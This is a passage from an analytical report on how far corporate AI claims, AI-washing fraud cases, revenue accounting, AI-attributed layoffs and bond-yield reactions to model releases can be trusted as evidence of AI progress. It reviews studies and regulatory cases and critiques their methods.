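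Li counted 246 "washing incidents", in which a firm talked about AI and then did no AI hiring for two years. They were most common among manufacturers and among smaller firms. These incidents make up between 1 and 2 percent of the firm-quarters in the period, but the definition is strict, because a firm that hired a single data scientist would not be counted. The count stops in mid-2022, since Li needed two years of later hiring data, so it doesn't cover empty talk during the boom that followed ChatGPT's release months later.

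Professional investors apparently distinguished between what firms said about AI ("talk") and their AI staffing ("walk"). In the working paper, a one standard deviation increase in walk was associated with about 0.28 more AI-focused funds holding a firm's shares, compared with an average of 0.83 funds. The same increase in talk was associated with only 0.05 more funds, and that gain disappeared when the firm had no AI staff.

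### Chinese firms and the problem of hindsight

Wen and Guo (2026), in *Talk, Walk, and Market Response*, repeated the comparison with about 2,300 companies listed in mainland China from 2018 to mid-2025, again excluding software firms. Their talk score multiplies the density of AI terms in a firm's reports by an exaggeration factor. They calculate that factor with Qwen-VL, a model that reads images and text, by comparing the firm's charts and pictures with the surrounding text. A vague stock picture beside grand claims raises the score, but a chart of measured accuracy doesn't.

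The "walk" measure combines the proportion of a firm's patents that cover inventions rather than minor designs, its spending on software and data recorded as assets, and the share of its wage bill that goes to research staff. These figures track technical investment in general more than AI investment, so a chemical company with many chemists would also score well.

The results resemble Li's. Firms that talked more about AI invested more, but changes in a firm's talk had almost no relation to changes in its investment. Among firms that had difficulty raising money, more talk was followed by slightly less investment. Shares gained about 1.3 percent over seven days for each standard deviation of talk. Among firms that the researchers labelled as AI washing, each standard deviation of talk went with a return about 7 percentage points lower over 180 days.

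That last figure depends on a label that uses later information. Wen and Guo labelled a firm as washing if its talk was in the top 30 percent of its industry and its investment over the *following* four quarters was in the bottom half. A firm that loses its main customer in March will cut investment and lose market value during the same year, and the loss in value will then look like a result of its earlier talk. The price fall is real, but it doesn't show that investors had found out the firm was exaggerating. Investors also couldn't have used the label at the time, because it depends on later investment. Li's indicator for unbacked talk in the working paper also looks four quarters ahead, so it has the same weakness.

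The threshold also largely determines how much washing researchers find. If talk and investment were unrelated, 15 percent of observations would be in the top 30 percent for talk and the bottom half for investment. Wen and Guo found 12.4 percent, slightly fewer than chance would produce, so some firms that talked about AI were evidently investing in it. They nevertheless presented the figure as a sign of widespread washing. Barrios and co-authors defined washers as firms in the top third for AI disclosure and the bottom third for AI staff, a rule that would label about 11 percent of firms as washers even if disclosure were unrelated to staffing.

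Firms with the washing label had also written unusually often about blockchain and the metaverse between 2017 and 2021, and Wen and Guo found no evidence that they had built a related business. This finding could help investors because a record of chasing earlier fashions is visible when a firm makes its AI claim, as it was for several of the companies that took AI names.

### Detecting washing automatically

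Regulators can't read every filing, so researchers have begun training software to flag suspicious ones. *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (Wen and Guo, 2026) describes a system that extracts claims from a firm's reports and checks whether its images, videos, patents, job advertisements and research spending support them. The system scored 0.882 on F1, a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both false alarms and missed cases. In a test with 14 regulatory analysts, its evidence reports cut case review time by 43 percent.

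The score probably overstates how well the system would find AI washing that nobody has identified yet. The researchers first marked firm-quarters as candidates when firms talked a lot about AI but invested little in it, then asked experts to review a sample. The system receives much of the same investment data, so it may partly have learned to reproduce the marking rule.

The number of candidates is also hard to believe. The rule required talk above the 75th percentile for a firm's industry and year, and investment below the 25th, so it could select at most a quarter of the sample. It selected 21,847 of 88,412 firm-quarters, or 24.7 percent, which would require nearly every firm in the top quarter for talk to be in the bottom quarter for investment. That contradicts the same researchers' other paper, in which firms that talked more invested slightly more.

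### Firms that say less than they do

Some firms have reasons to disclose less about AI than their real investment would justify, a practice called *AI hushing*. A retailer that has found a better way to set prices, for example, may not want competitors to copy it. Ju (2025), in *Caught up in the AI rat race*, measured washing and hushing on one scale by ranking firms against their peers. A firm in the eighth decile of its peer group for disclosure of past AI investment and the third decile for AI-skilled staff scores plus five. If the two ranks were swapped, it would score minus five and count as hushing.

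Ju found that firms rarely disclosed AI in proportion to their investment in it. Buying shares in the firms that most understated their AI investment and shorting those that most overstated it would have earned abnormal returns over the next one to two years, which suggests that share prices undervalued the first group relative to the second. Lawsuits over AI claims were concentrated among firms with high overstatement scores, so the scale picks up some of what courts consider exaggeration.

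Competition could lead firms to say more about AI, because investors' approval becomes more valuable, or less, because secrets become more worth keeping. Ju measured competitive pressure by comparing rivals' accumulated research spending with the firm's own. Firms under more pressure increased both investment and disclosure, but disclosure grew faster, so the net effect was AI washing. A newer abstract of *Caught up in the AI rat race* reports the same result when the pressure comes from AI breakthroughs.

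The ranking method measures firms only relative to their peers, so positive and negative scores will roughly cancel in any year. If every firm doubled its AI talk without hiring anyone, no rank would change and the average score would stay the same. The method can therefore identify which firms exaggerate more than others, but not how much firms exaggerate overall in a boom, which is what a forecaster most needs to know.

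Li's figures give a rough idea of how many firms employ AI staff without talking about AI. In a larger sample that includes firms that never mentioned AI, 52 percent of the observations come from companies that employed someone in an AI-related job at some point, and 37 percent come from companies that ever talked about AI. At least 15 percent, the difference between the two, therefore come from companies that had AI staff but never discussed AI. Many of these companies were probably doing very little with AI, since one such employee is enough to count.

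### Talk and spending

Economists at the US Federal Reserve's regional banks have compared what companies, including technology companies, say about AI with what they spend. Kalyani, Ozkan and colleagues counted a more than fivefold increase in sentences mentioning AI on earnings calls after ChatGPT's release, and then looked at whether this was "cheap talk". The St. Louis Fed's *AI Hype or Reality?* (2024) found that capital and research spending did not appear to rise in step with executives' talk.

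*Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?*, by Kalyani and the San Francisco Fed economist Huiyu Li (2026), defines a firm as "AI-positive" if it talked about AI unusually often and favourably. AI-positive firms had lower investment growth than other firms in 2023, but about 25 percentage points higher growth in the first three quarters of 2025. Kalyani told Fortune that researchers "trust what people do, not what they say", and that the 2024 work had found no link between positive talk and investment (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Fed study*).

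Nearly all of the difference came from a few companies. Capital spending by AI-positive firms grew 11 percent in 2025, and the largest 1 percent of firms contributed 10 percentage points of that, mostly Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta. Many of the other AI-positive firms did not increase their investment significantly, according to Kalyani and Li.

Such a total can mislead because it gives the biggest spenders most of the weight. Suppose 99 firms each spend $1 billion a year, one spends $100 billion, and all 100 praise AI. If only the largest firm raises its spending, by half, the group's spending grows about 25 percent, although the other 99 firms spent no more than before. The total is the right figure for estimating how many chips AI developers will have, but not for judging whether a typical firm's AI talk leads to investment. On that second question, the evidence agrees fairly well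 with Li's.

The smaller firms may not need to invest much themselves, because the companies they rent AI from, such as Microsoft, make the investment. On their calls, the smaller firms describe using AI in products and customer service, and the giants say they are building data centres to meet that demand.

### What the measures miss

The biggest gap in the staffing measures is that they miss AI that firms buy from other companies. An insurer that pays for an AI assistant for all 5,000 of its employees may have changed its work completely and still have a walk score near zero. Li tried to prevent this mismatch by excluding passages that ChatGPT identified as describing outsourcing. But passages that didn't make clear who was doing the work were kept, so some of Li's empty talkers may have been firms that bought AI. The problem has probably grown since 2022, because firms can now buy general-purpose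 models to do work that once required their own specialists.

Employees write their own résumés, and a boom gives them, like firms, a reason to add fashionable words. Someone who built spreadsheets in 2019 may describe the same job as "machine learning" in 2024. A firm's share of AI staff can also rise without hiring. If a firm with 10 AI jobs among 1,000 cuts 200 other jobs, its share rises from 1 percent to 1.25 percent.

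Language models make mistakes when they read the text. Wen and Guo checked their image-reading model against human judgments of 500 documents and found a rank correlation of 0.81. That is good, but it leaves about a third of the variation in rankings unexplained. If these errors are random, they matter little when researchers average over thousands of calls, but they are a serious problem for someone who uses the score to accuse one firm.

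Li's results are of limited use to forecasters because the sample excludes technology companies such as Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet, whose claims bear most directly on AI progress, and Anthropic and OpenAI were not publicly traded in those years. Knowing that manufacturers talked about AI without hiring for it does little to help forecasters judge whether a developer exaggerates what its newest model can do.

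### Counting mentions of AI

Journalists and analysts often use a simpler measure, the number of companies that mention AI. Butters (2026), in *Highest Number of S&P 500 Earnings Calls Citing “AI”*, reported that the term came up on 337 calls by companies in the S&P 500 index between mid-March and mid-June 2026, against a ten-year average of 103. The share of firms "talking about AI" varies widely with what the researcher counts:

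| What counts | When | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Any use of the term "AI" on an earnings call, S&P 500 companies (Butters) | Spring 2026 | About two-thirds |
| Unusually frequent and favourable AI discussion on a call (Kalyani and Li) | Third quarter of 2025 | Almost 25% |
| Any mention of AI on a call, all listed US firms (Li) | Mid-2024 | About 20% |
| AI disclosure in an annual report (Cao and colleagues) | 2023 | 20% |
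| Talk of current in-house AI work on a call, among firms that mentioned AI at least once (Li) | 2016 to mid-2024 | Under 25% of firm-quarters |

About a third of firms with 250 or more employees were using AI in February 2026, according to a Census Bureau survey that Kalyani and Li cite. About twice that share of S&P 500 companies mentioned AI a few weeks later, but the S&P 500 contains much larger firms, which may well use it more.

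The number of firms that mention AI can rise because more firms use it, because existing users have started talking about it, or because non-users have started mentioning it when it became fashionable. Suppose that 30 of 100 firms use AI, and that 15 of the users and 10 of the others mention it. A year later the same 30 firms use it, but 25 of them and 30 of the others mention it. The count has risen from 25 to 55, although adoption hasn't changed. The count can also stay flat while adoption rises, if firms start using AI without mentioning it.

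Word lists also count some ordinary software as AI. In the filings Cao and colleagues studied, the most frequent AI term before 2018 was "business intelligence", which often means reporting software. Without the later ChatGPT check, a count based on that list would have shown a lot of AI in 2012.

Mentioning AI also no longer distinguishes one large company from another. FactSet, the data company that publishes Butters's counts, compared S&P 500 companies by whether they had cited AI on earnings calls for the last quarter of 2025. From the end of December to 10 March 2026, shares of companies that cited AI rose 1.5 percent on average, while shares of the others rose 5.6 percent. The gap shrinks to half a percentage point when measured from September. Since 94 percent of information technology companies cited AI, much of the comparison is between technology and other industries.

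Forecasters can learn more from what firms say about AI than from how often they mention it. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) used a language model to classify about 911,000 sentences on productivity from the earnings calls of 5,198 firms. By the end of 2025, about 15 percent of these sentences mentioned AI, up from almost none before ChatGPT. About 95 percent of the sentences that mentioned AI referred to gains the firm expected, compared with about three-quarters of the other sentences. The 95 percent share was the same in 2023 and 2025. A classifier that mislabeled one sentence in 20 could have produced the entire remaining 5 percent. A sustained fall in the share of AI sentences about expected gains would be better evidence that firms are benefiting from AI than another record number of mentions, but only if executives are more careful about gains they report than about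 gains they predict.

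## Fraud cases, revenue figures and layoffs attributed to AI

Staffing data give only an indirect check on a firm's claims about AI. Regulators can check those claims better because they can demand a company's internal messages and compare them with what it told investors. The SEC has done this in a small number of AI-washing cases since 2024.

### Claims that regulators checked

Nate, a New York start-up, promised that when a customer tapped "buy" on any online shop, its shopping app would use AI to fill in the size, address and payment details. In April 2025 the SEC sued its founder, Albert Saniger, alleging that he had raised more than $42 million by lying about the app's use of AI (SEC, 2025).

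In February 2020 an investor asked Saniger how often a human had to step in. He answered that automation succeeded 93 to 97 percent of the time, and more than 99 percent on the sites his customers used most. The SEC alleges that contract workers in the Philippines and elsewhere were placing virtually every order by hand at the time. In June 2021, the month a second funding round closed, an employee told Saniger that the automation rate was "essentially zero".

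The investor had also tried the app, and it had worked. According to the SEC, Saniger kept engineers on standby during demonstrations and gave them a "VIP" list of potential investors so that staff could complete their orders quickly. A parcel looks the same whether software or a person ordered it, so one successful purchase told the investor very little. Placing a thousand orders at once would have been a better test, because a call centre would have struggled with them. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York adds in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* that Saniger restricted access to the company's automation figures and called them a "trade secret".

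Saniger sold $3 million of his own shares in June 2021. A year later a news article questioned Nate's use of AI, the next funding round failed, and the company closed in January 2023. Its investors lost nearly all they had invested. Saniger has pleaded not guilty, so all this remains an allegation. He faces up to 20 years in prison on each of two criminal charges. *The First Real Test* (2026), a June client note from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, describes the case as the first over AI disclosure to head towards a trial.

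The product was plausible. In January 2025, OpenAI released a system that could fill in web forms and place orders, so an investor who believed Saniger in 2020 would have thought this ability arrived about five years earlier than it did.

Presto Automation sold restaurants a system that took drive-through orders by voice. *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (SEC, 2025) found that Presto had falsely told investors that the product eliminated human order taking. Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings. Its software turned speech into text, and workers abroad, mainly in the Philippines and India, then typed in every order. In an improved version that Presto began testing in June 2023, workers still entered about 70 percent of orders. Before September 2022, the only units in use ran on another company's technology, which Presto described as its own.

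Presto also reported "non-intervention" rates above 95 percent, but it counted only interventions by the restaurant's staff. If staff step in on five of 100 orders and workers in Manila type in all 100, the non-intervention rate is 95 percent and the true automation rate is zero. Some Presto executives saw the problem, and one complained in January 2023 that "AI is doing NONE of the work". An analyst who covered the shares had assumed that any human help counted as an intervention, and learned otherwise only in November 2023, after the SEC had begun investigating. Forecasters who rely on published automation rates can make the same mistake even when no figures are fabricated.

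Two earlier cases involved investment advisers' claims to their clients. The SEC (2024) found that Delphia had falsely claimed to use clients' data and machine learning to predict which companies were "about to make it big". It also found that Global Predictions had falsely called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". Both firms settled without admitting or denying the findings.

The newest SEC case, *GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili* (2026), is about forecasts. In the August settlement, the SEC alleged that the Florida start-up had projected annual revenue of up to $250 million by 2024 for its online marketplace for AI products. The marketplace was still in testing until 2022 and never became commercially viable. The company's valuation of more than $200 million was the founder's own estimate, and its supposed waiting list of customers did not exist. More than 4,000 people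 invested an average of about $1,300 each. The SEC accused the founder of negligence, which doesn't require intent to deceive, so he may have believed his projections.

The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, has brought similar cases over sales to customers. CFO Dive, a news site for finance chiefs, reports that buyers lost roughly $19 million on products from the start-up Air AI, which had made false claims about how much customers would earn.

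| Company | Money involved | Sanction |
|---|---|---|
| Delphia | Marketing to clients, no share sale at issue | $225,000 fine |
| Global Predictions | Marketing to clients, no share sale at issue | $175,000 fine |
| Presto | $65 million from two share sales | Order to stop, no fine |
| Nate | More than $42 million from investors | None yet, case pending |
| GenesisAI | More than $5.3 million from investors | Founder to pay a $50,000 fine, and to give up $50,000 plus about $9,000 interest |
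| Air AI | About $19 million lost by customers | $50,000 |

The GenesisAI founder will pay about 2 percent of what the company raised. The SEC took Presto's poor finances into account, and Air AI's operators could not afford to pay more. A company that has already spent the money therefore has little to lose from a fine. The penalty for exaggerating is then small, as in the reporting-bias model when the cost parameter is low, although individuals sometimes face harsher punishment. The former chief executive of Kubient, an advertising company, went to prison for a year and a day. According to Quinn Emanuel, Kubient had told investors, without data to support the claim, that its AI prevented about 300 percent more advertising fraud than competitors' products.

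### How exaggeration comes to light

The Presto case shows that a company can sell shares to professional investors while people do the work it attributes to AI. If the SEC proves its case against Saniger, it will also show that a founder can deceive investors who try the product for themselves. But nobody can tell from such cases how many companies do this.

The number of fraud cases doesn't show how many companies mislead investors about AI, because the share that regulators catch is unknown. Ten cases in a year could mean 20 such companies if regulators catch half of them, or 1,000 if they catch one in a hundred. Staffing data are better for estimating how common empty AI talk is, because researchers can use them to score firms that nobody has accused of anything.

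The number of cases also depends on the regulator's staffing and priorities. *SEC Enforcement 2025 Year in Review*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, reports that new SEC actions fell 27 percent to 313 in the 2025 fiscal year, the fewest in a decade, as the agency lost staff and its new leaders changed priorities. In fiscal 2026 the SEC filed 235 standalone actions, about a quarter fewer (SEC, 2026). These totals cover every kind of securities violation, and they fell while companies were talking about AI more than ever. A drop in AI-washing cases over the same years would therefore be weak evidence that companies had become more honest.

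Fraud cases usually begin when an outsider has a reason to investigate. iLearningEngines, which sold AI training software, was worth $1.4 billion when it went public through a merger in April 2024. That August the short seller Hindenburg Research reported that most of its revenue did not exist, and the shares fell 54 percent. In April 2026 prosecutors charged two former executives with fraud, alleging that false sales had at times made up more than 90 percent of annual revenue, according to CFO Dive. One prospective investor had found "no trace" of a customer that was supposedly paying $50 million a year. Hindenburg could profit from exposing the company because its shares were publicly traded, but nobody has the same incentive to investigate a private start-up.

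Failure also makes detection more likely. Nate collapsed before it had working AI. A founder who faked a product in 2020 and had it working by 2022 would probably have satisfied investors and faced no lawsuit, so the cases are likely to make early exaggeration look more ruinous than it usually is. The cases also mostly involve claims that records can contradict, such as an automation rate. Vague claims that a company's AI is transformative are nearly absent, although they may be far more common.

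None of these companies was developing the most advanced AI models, so the cases provide almost no evidence about whether Anthropic, Google or OpenAI exaggerate what their systems can do.

### Gross and net revenue

Revenue is harder to fabricate than an automation rate, especially for an audited company, and some forecasters use it as a proxy for AI capability. But two companies can honestly report very different revenue from identical sales.

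On 29 September 2026, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI's annualised revenue was nearing $70 billion and that sales to businesses had more than doubled since July. Annualised revenue is usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12. Nine days later, Mills's *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026) put the figure at $50 billion. Sources said the higher number had counted sales through partners in full, which is also how Anthropic counts them. The Irish Times' *OpenAI tells investors revenue run rate is $20bn below earlier indication* (2026) reported that OpenAI itself had earlier indicated the $70 billion figure. KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*, a Reuters story, cites a person familiar with the matter who said OpenAI had since told investors it was almost $50 billion.

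Partners here are companies, such as cloud providers, that sell access to a developer's models and keep part of the price. *Gross* counting records everything the customer pays and treats the partner's share as a cost. *Net* counting records only what the developer receives. Take an invented developer that sells $40 million of access directly, while a partner sells another $30 million and keeps $20 million of it:

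| Millions of dollars | Gross | Net |
|---|---|---|
| Direct sales | 40 | 40 |
| Sales through the partner | 30 | 10 |
| Revenue | 70 | 50 |
| Partner's share, recorded as a cost | −20 | 0 |
| Left for the developer | 50 | 50 |

The developer has the same customers, models and money whether it reports revenue gross or net. US accounting rules allow either method, depending on the contract. Broadly, a company reports gross if it controls the service before the customer receives it, and net if it only arranges someone else's sale. A travel agent who sells a $500 ticket for a $25 commission normally reports $25 in revenue.

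An inflated revenue figure has a modest effect on a forecast based only on the level of revenue. Under the AI Futures Project's rule of thumb, tenfold revenue goes with 15 more points on an index of AI tests, so a figure 1.4 times the true one overstates progress by about 2.2 points. That equals two to two and a half months of growth at the five- to sevenfold annual rate the group expects.

The error can be much larger if the accounting method changes between two figures. Suppose a developer's annualised revenue was $40 billion in July and $50 billion in September, both net. It grew 25 percent in two months, which would multiply revenue by 3.8 over a year. If the September figure were gross, at $70 billion, growth would appear to be 75 percent, which would multiply revenue by almost 29 over a year. Some of the reported doubling in OpenAI's business sales could have come from this kind of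 change, though Mills's sources did not say so.

Growth rates can mislead even when the accounting method stays the same. If the developer in the table doubles its sales through the partner and sells no more directly, gross revenue rises 43 percent, from $70 million to $100 million, while net revenue rises 20 percent, from $50 million to $60 million. Gross revenue is the better measure of demand for the models, and net revenue is the better measure of how much money the developer has to spend on chips. Comparing Anthropic's total with OpenAI's $50 billion is a mistake because it sets one company's gross revenue against another's net revenue.

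AI shares fell on the day of the report, evidently in response to the revision (Wheatley, 2026, *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*). OpenAI's sales had not fallen, but investors who had taken the $70 billion as money OpenAI would receive had good reason to lower their estimates.

PYMNTS's *SEC’s AI Disclosure Scrutiny Meets Growing Unease Over Infrastructure Financing* (2026) reports that by November the SEC was scrutinising AI companies' disclosures amid concern about *circular financing*. In such a deal, a supplier might invest $10 billion in an AI developer that then spends the money on the supplier's chips. The supplier's revenue rises by the full amount, although no outside customer has paid yet.

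### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

A company that cuts jobs can tell investors that demand has fallen or that AI now does the work. The second explanation is more flattering, and forecasters may read it as evidence that AI can replace the laid-off workers.

Fortune reported in December 2026 that Goldman Sachs had counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. US employers lay off or dismiss roughly 1.7 million people in a typical month, so the attributed layoffs are about 0.3 percent of the total. The count depends on the reasons companies give. Suppose a firm cuts 200 call-centre jobs, 150 because customers are calling less and 50 because a chatbot answers some of the remaining calls. If the firm blames AI for the whole cut, it adds 200 layoffs to the count when AI caused only 50.

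Companies may also cut jobs because they expect AI to do the work later, or to pay for AI spending. Neither is evidence of what AI can do now. Layoff figures could also understate AI's effect, since a firm that uses AI to avoid replacing people who leave makes no layoffs. Goldman itself sees AI holding down employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry.

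Economists studying broader data have mostly found a smaller effect of AI on jobs than the layoff announcements suggest. In October 2025 the Yale Budget Lab compared how fast the mix of American occupations had changed since ChatGPT's release with how fast it changed after earlier technologies such as the internet, and found no discernible disruption. In January 2026 the consultancy Oxford Economics argued that output per worker would be growing faster if AI were replacing people on a large scale, and suspected some firms of presenting ordinary cuts as AI progress to please investors. Both studies use data from before the much stronger models of 2026, so they are better evidence about the early announcements than about recent ones.

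Large employers in New York must notify the state of mass layoffs, and since March 2025 the form has included a checkbox for "technological innovation or automation" as a reason. Bloomberg reported in February 2026 that none of the companies that had filed, including Amazon and Goldman Sachs, had yet ticked it.

AI may still have replaced some workers in New York. Employers have reasons to leave the box on the state form empty, since ticking it could bring bad publicity and questions from politicians, and a manager who cut jobs for several reasons can tell themselves that AI wasn't really one of them. The same firm gains from naming AI to shareholders and leaving it off the form. The number of jobs that AI has replaced probably lies between the two accounts, so a forecaster who has seen only the announcements should lower their estimate.

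## What bond yields, share prices and capital spending reveal about AI progress

An AI company that exaggerates what its product can do may raise its own share price, but it has no reason to care about the price of a US government bond. Several economists have therefore tried to infer investors' beliefs about AI from *bond yields*. A bond's yield is the annual return a buyer earns by holding the bond until the government repays it. The yield falls when the price rises. A bond that will pay $100 in ten years costs $67.56 at a yield of 4 percent and $68.21 at 3.9 percent. The difference between those yields, a tenth of a percentage point, is ten *basis points*.

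### Interest rates and expected growth

In a January 2023 online essay, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that investors who expected AI to transform the world would drive up long-term real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. People who expect to be much richer soon have little reason to save and good reason to borrow, and people who expect to die soon also have little reason to save. In both cases, lenders are scarcer and can charge more.

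The standard formula is

r = ρ + σg,

where r is the real interest rate, g is the growth rate, ρ is how much people discount the future (partly because they might not live to see it), and σ is how much they dislike having less in some years than in others. With σ at 1 and ρ at 1 percent, growth of 2 percent gives a real rate of 3 percent. Growth of 30 percent a year, which some researchers think very advanced AI could cause, gives 31 percent.

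The real rate on 30-year US bonds was 1.6 percent at the end of 2022. Chow and his co-authors concluded that investors either thought transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or were making an enormous mistake.

The low rate is better evidence against investors being nearly certain of a boom than against their seeing a modest chance of one. The formula gives the rate when growth is certain. Suppose instead that investors see a 10 percent chance of a permanent jump to 30 percent growth, starting now. With the same ρ and σ, the 30-year rate rises only from 3.0 to 3.4 percent. An extra $100 is worth very little to people who have become extremely rich, so the bond's price depends almost entirely on what happens if there is no jump. A 50 percent chance would raise the rate to 5.4 percent. A 10 or 50 percent chance of imminent extinction has nearly the same effect as the same chance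 of a boom.

The link between growth and real interest rates is also weak in practice. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) found that higher real rates in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada tended to precede faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. But growth expectations accounted for at most 10 percent of the variation in real rates in the paper's main regressions. An ageing population can change rates as much as a modest acceleration in growth would.

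Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) raises a different objection, that economic growth "is not really one thing". If AI brings goods that don't exist yet, such as a cure for ageing, people may want to save for them, so rates need not rise. Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (March 2026) discusses why rates still did not reflect Silicon Valley's growth expectations.

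### Why shares are harder to read

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue in *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines* that trying to extract a forecast from share prices is futile. They start from the formula P = D/r, where P is the share price, D is the yearly profit per share and r is the rate at which investors discount future money. A company that will earn $10 a share every year is worth $200 a share at a rate of 5 percent. If AI doubles its profit to $20 a share but raises the rate to 15 percent, the share price falls to about $133.

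If profits grow at the same rate as the economy, the price of shares is next year's profit divided by r − g, so faster growth lowers share prices in general when σ is above 1 and raises them when σ is below 1. For example, if ρ is 3 percent and expected growth doubles from 2 to 4 percent, a σ of 2 means that the real rate rises from 7 to 11 percent and shares fall from 20 to about 14 times profits. With a σ of 0.5, the rate rises only from 4 to 5 percent and shares double from 50 to 100 times profits. Chow and his co-authors state this condition backwards, but the estimate they cite as an example, equivalent to a σ of 10, does imply that faster growth lowers share prices.

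They give three more reasons for distrusting share prices. Shares become worthless if AI kills everyone, so a high price can reflect only hopes of a good outcome. A company that builds transformative AI may not keep the profits, because it has promised to share them or a government seizes them. The company may also be unlisted, as OpenAI was. When they wrote, OpenAI also illustrated the second reason because it capped its investors' profits, but it removed the cap in 2025, which weakens the example.

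Readers of the essay replied that investors could avoid part of the problem by comparing AI shares with other shares. Suppose the discount rate doubles from 5 to 10 percent while Nvidia's expected profits triple and a soft-drink company's stay the same. Nvidia's shares rise 50 percent and the drink company's fall 50 percent, so the ratio between them triples, matching the rise in Nvidia's expected profits. The comparison removes the effect of the discount rate, but it still shows only how much profit investors expect Nvidia to make, not when AI will reach a given level of ability.

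Another reader pointed out that nobody can observe what Nvidia would be worth without AI. Nvidia was worth about $400 billion when the comment was written and $4.8 trillion by April 2026, so investors have raised their estimate of its future profits. They may expect more capable AI, more customers for existing AI, or less competition from other chip makers.

A third reply is that share prices may be a more reliable signal than bond yields. Clients pay fund managers to pick shares that will beat other shares, so managers have a reason to correct wrong share prices. Hardly anyone pays them to work out whether the chance of extinction is 1 percent or 10 percent, so an error in long-term interest rates might last much longer. Chow and his co-authors think an investor who expects transformative AI sooner than others do could profit by betting that rates will rise. This bet pays only if other investors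 change their minds while money still matters.

### Bond yields around model releases

Interest rates depend on so many things that their changes around AI news may be more informative than their level. Andrews and Farboodi published the first study of these changes, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, in 2025 and thoroughly revised it in July 2026. The revised version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or xAI released a major model.

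US government bond yields fell around these dates, by more than ten basis points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Yields on inflation-linked bonds fell similarly. A ten-basis-point fall raises the price of a ten-year bond by about 1 percent, which is a lot for a safe asset traded in huge volumes. In MIT Sloan's *What the bond market has to say about generative AI*, Andrews called a fall "very, very surprising" because he had thought growth expectations might rise.

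Many of the releases came close together, with 16 of the 30 in 2025. A day might be three days after one release and ten days before another, so either could have caused its yield change. Andrews and Farboodi used a regression that treats the change on such a day as the sum of a "three days after" effect and a "ten days before" effect, and estimates all the effects at once. The method assumes that every release has the same pattern of effects, which is doubtful.

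To find out how often falls of this size happen by chance, they ran a *permutation test*. For each calendar year, they picked as many random dates as there were releases, then calculated the yield change around those dates. They repeated this 5,000 times and compared the real result with the random ones. If 2 percent of the random sets had produced a larger fall, the p-value would be about 4 percent, after doubling to allow for large rises as well. The test is valid if the companies' release dates are as good as random within each year.

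That assumption fails if companies hurry out a model after a rival's release, because real dates would then cluster more than random ones. A *time-shift test* allows for clustering. It keeps the release dates fixed and slides the whole record of yields forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days, so the same pattern of dates falls on the wrong yields. Neighbouring shifts give almost the same answer, so the test uses a stricter count. If 5 of the 398 shifts produced a larger fall, the p-value would be 6 percent instead of the 3 percent from simple counting. The test is valid if yields behaved in the same general way throughout the period. It leaves out releases after 7 July 2025 because it needs 199 trading days of data after the last release.

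Andrews and Farboodi also sorted the releases into good and bad news about AI progress, using a Metaculus question on when someone will announce the first general AI system. Metaculus combines its users' forecasts. A release counted as good news if the median date moved earlier in the 15 trading days before and after it, and as bad news if the date moved later. This gave 17 good releases and 13 bad ones.

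The table shows the p-values for each group. The study adjusts them because, with 12 kinds of bond, there is a greater chance that at least one will move a lot by luck.

| Releases | Permutation, 15 days either side | Permutation, 30 days either side | Time-shift, 15 days either side | Time-shift, 30 days either side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 good-news releases | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
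| 13 bad-news releases | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The falls in yields are concentrated around good news and are much clearer over 15 days than over 30. A strong result for one group and a weak result for the other could arise by chance, so they don't prove that the groups differ. A better check is to compare the falls with how far the Metaculus date moved. Yields fell more when the date moved earlier by more over 15 days, with a rank correlation of up to 0.61, but the correlation over 30 days was only about 0.2 and could easily be chance.

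The falls in yields don't depend on any single release. This matters because OpenAI and Anthropic both released models on 14 March 2023, four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, when yields were falling for other reasons. But removing some combinations of two or three dates makes the result statistically unreliable.

The S&P 500 and Nvidia's shares moved about as much around releases as around random dates, but shareholders may still have reacted to the releases. If Nvidia's daily returns have a standard deviation of 3 percent, chance alone moves its price by about 23 percent over 60 trading days and shifts the average move across 30 separate 60-day windows by about 4 percent. A typical release could therefore have moved Nvidia's shares by 5 percent without the study detecting it.

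### How the findings changed between versions

The September 2025 version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper analysed 15 releases from 2023 and 2024 by five developers, including the Chinese company DeepSeek. It used one permutation test to compare median yield changes around the releases with those around random dates. Andrews and Farboodi later doubled the sample, added a time-shift test and separated good news from bad.

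In the earlier version, the two economists compared two Metaculus forecasts. Around the typical release, forecasters' date for "weakly general" AI, a lower standard, moved earlier, but their date for the first general AI showed no clear movement. The economists took this as a sign that the releases had been at least partly encouraging. They now use the forecast for the first general AI to decide which releases were good news.

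The 2026 list also changes some dates from the 2025 list. It moves Grok 1.5 from 28 March to 15 May 2024 and Google's Gemini 2.0 from December 2024 to January 2025. It also replaces OpenAI's o1 with its preview version, released 12 weeks earlier. Each choice is defensible, because companies announce, preview and release a model on different days. But choosing among these dates gives a researcher some freedom to change the result, even unintentionally.

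### What a fall in yields could mean

By the formula r = ρ + σg, yields should rise when investors expect faster growth or a greater risk of extinction, so a fall means they expect less of one or both. With σ at 2, the average release in the 2026 version implies that investors cut either their forecast of annual consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points or their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or unlimited abundance) by 0.098 points. The second figure was 0.208 in the 2025 version.

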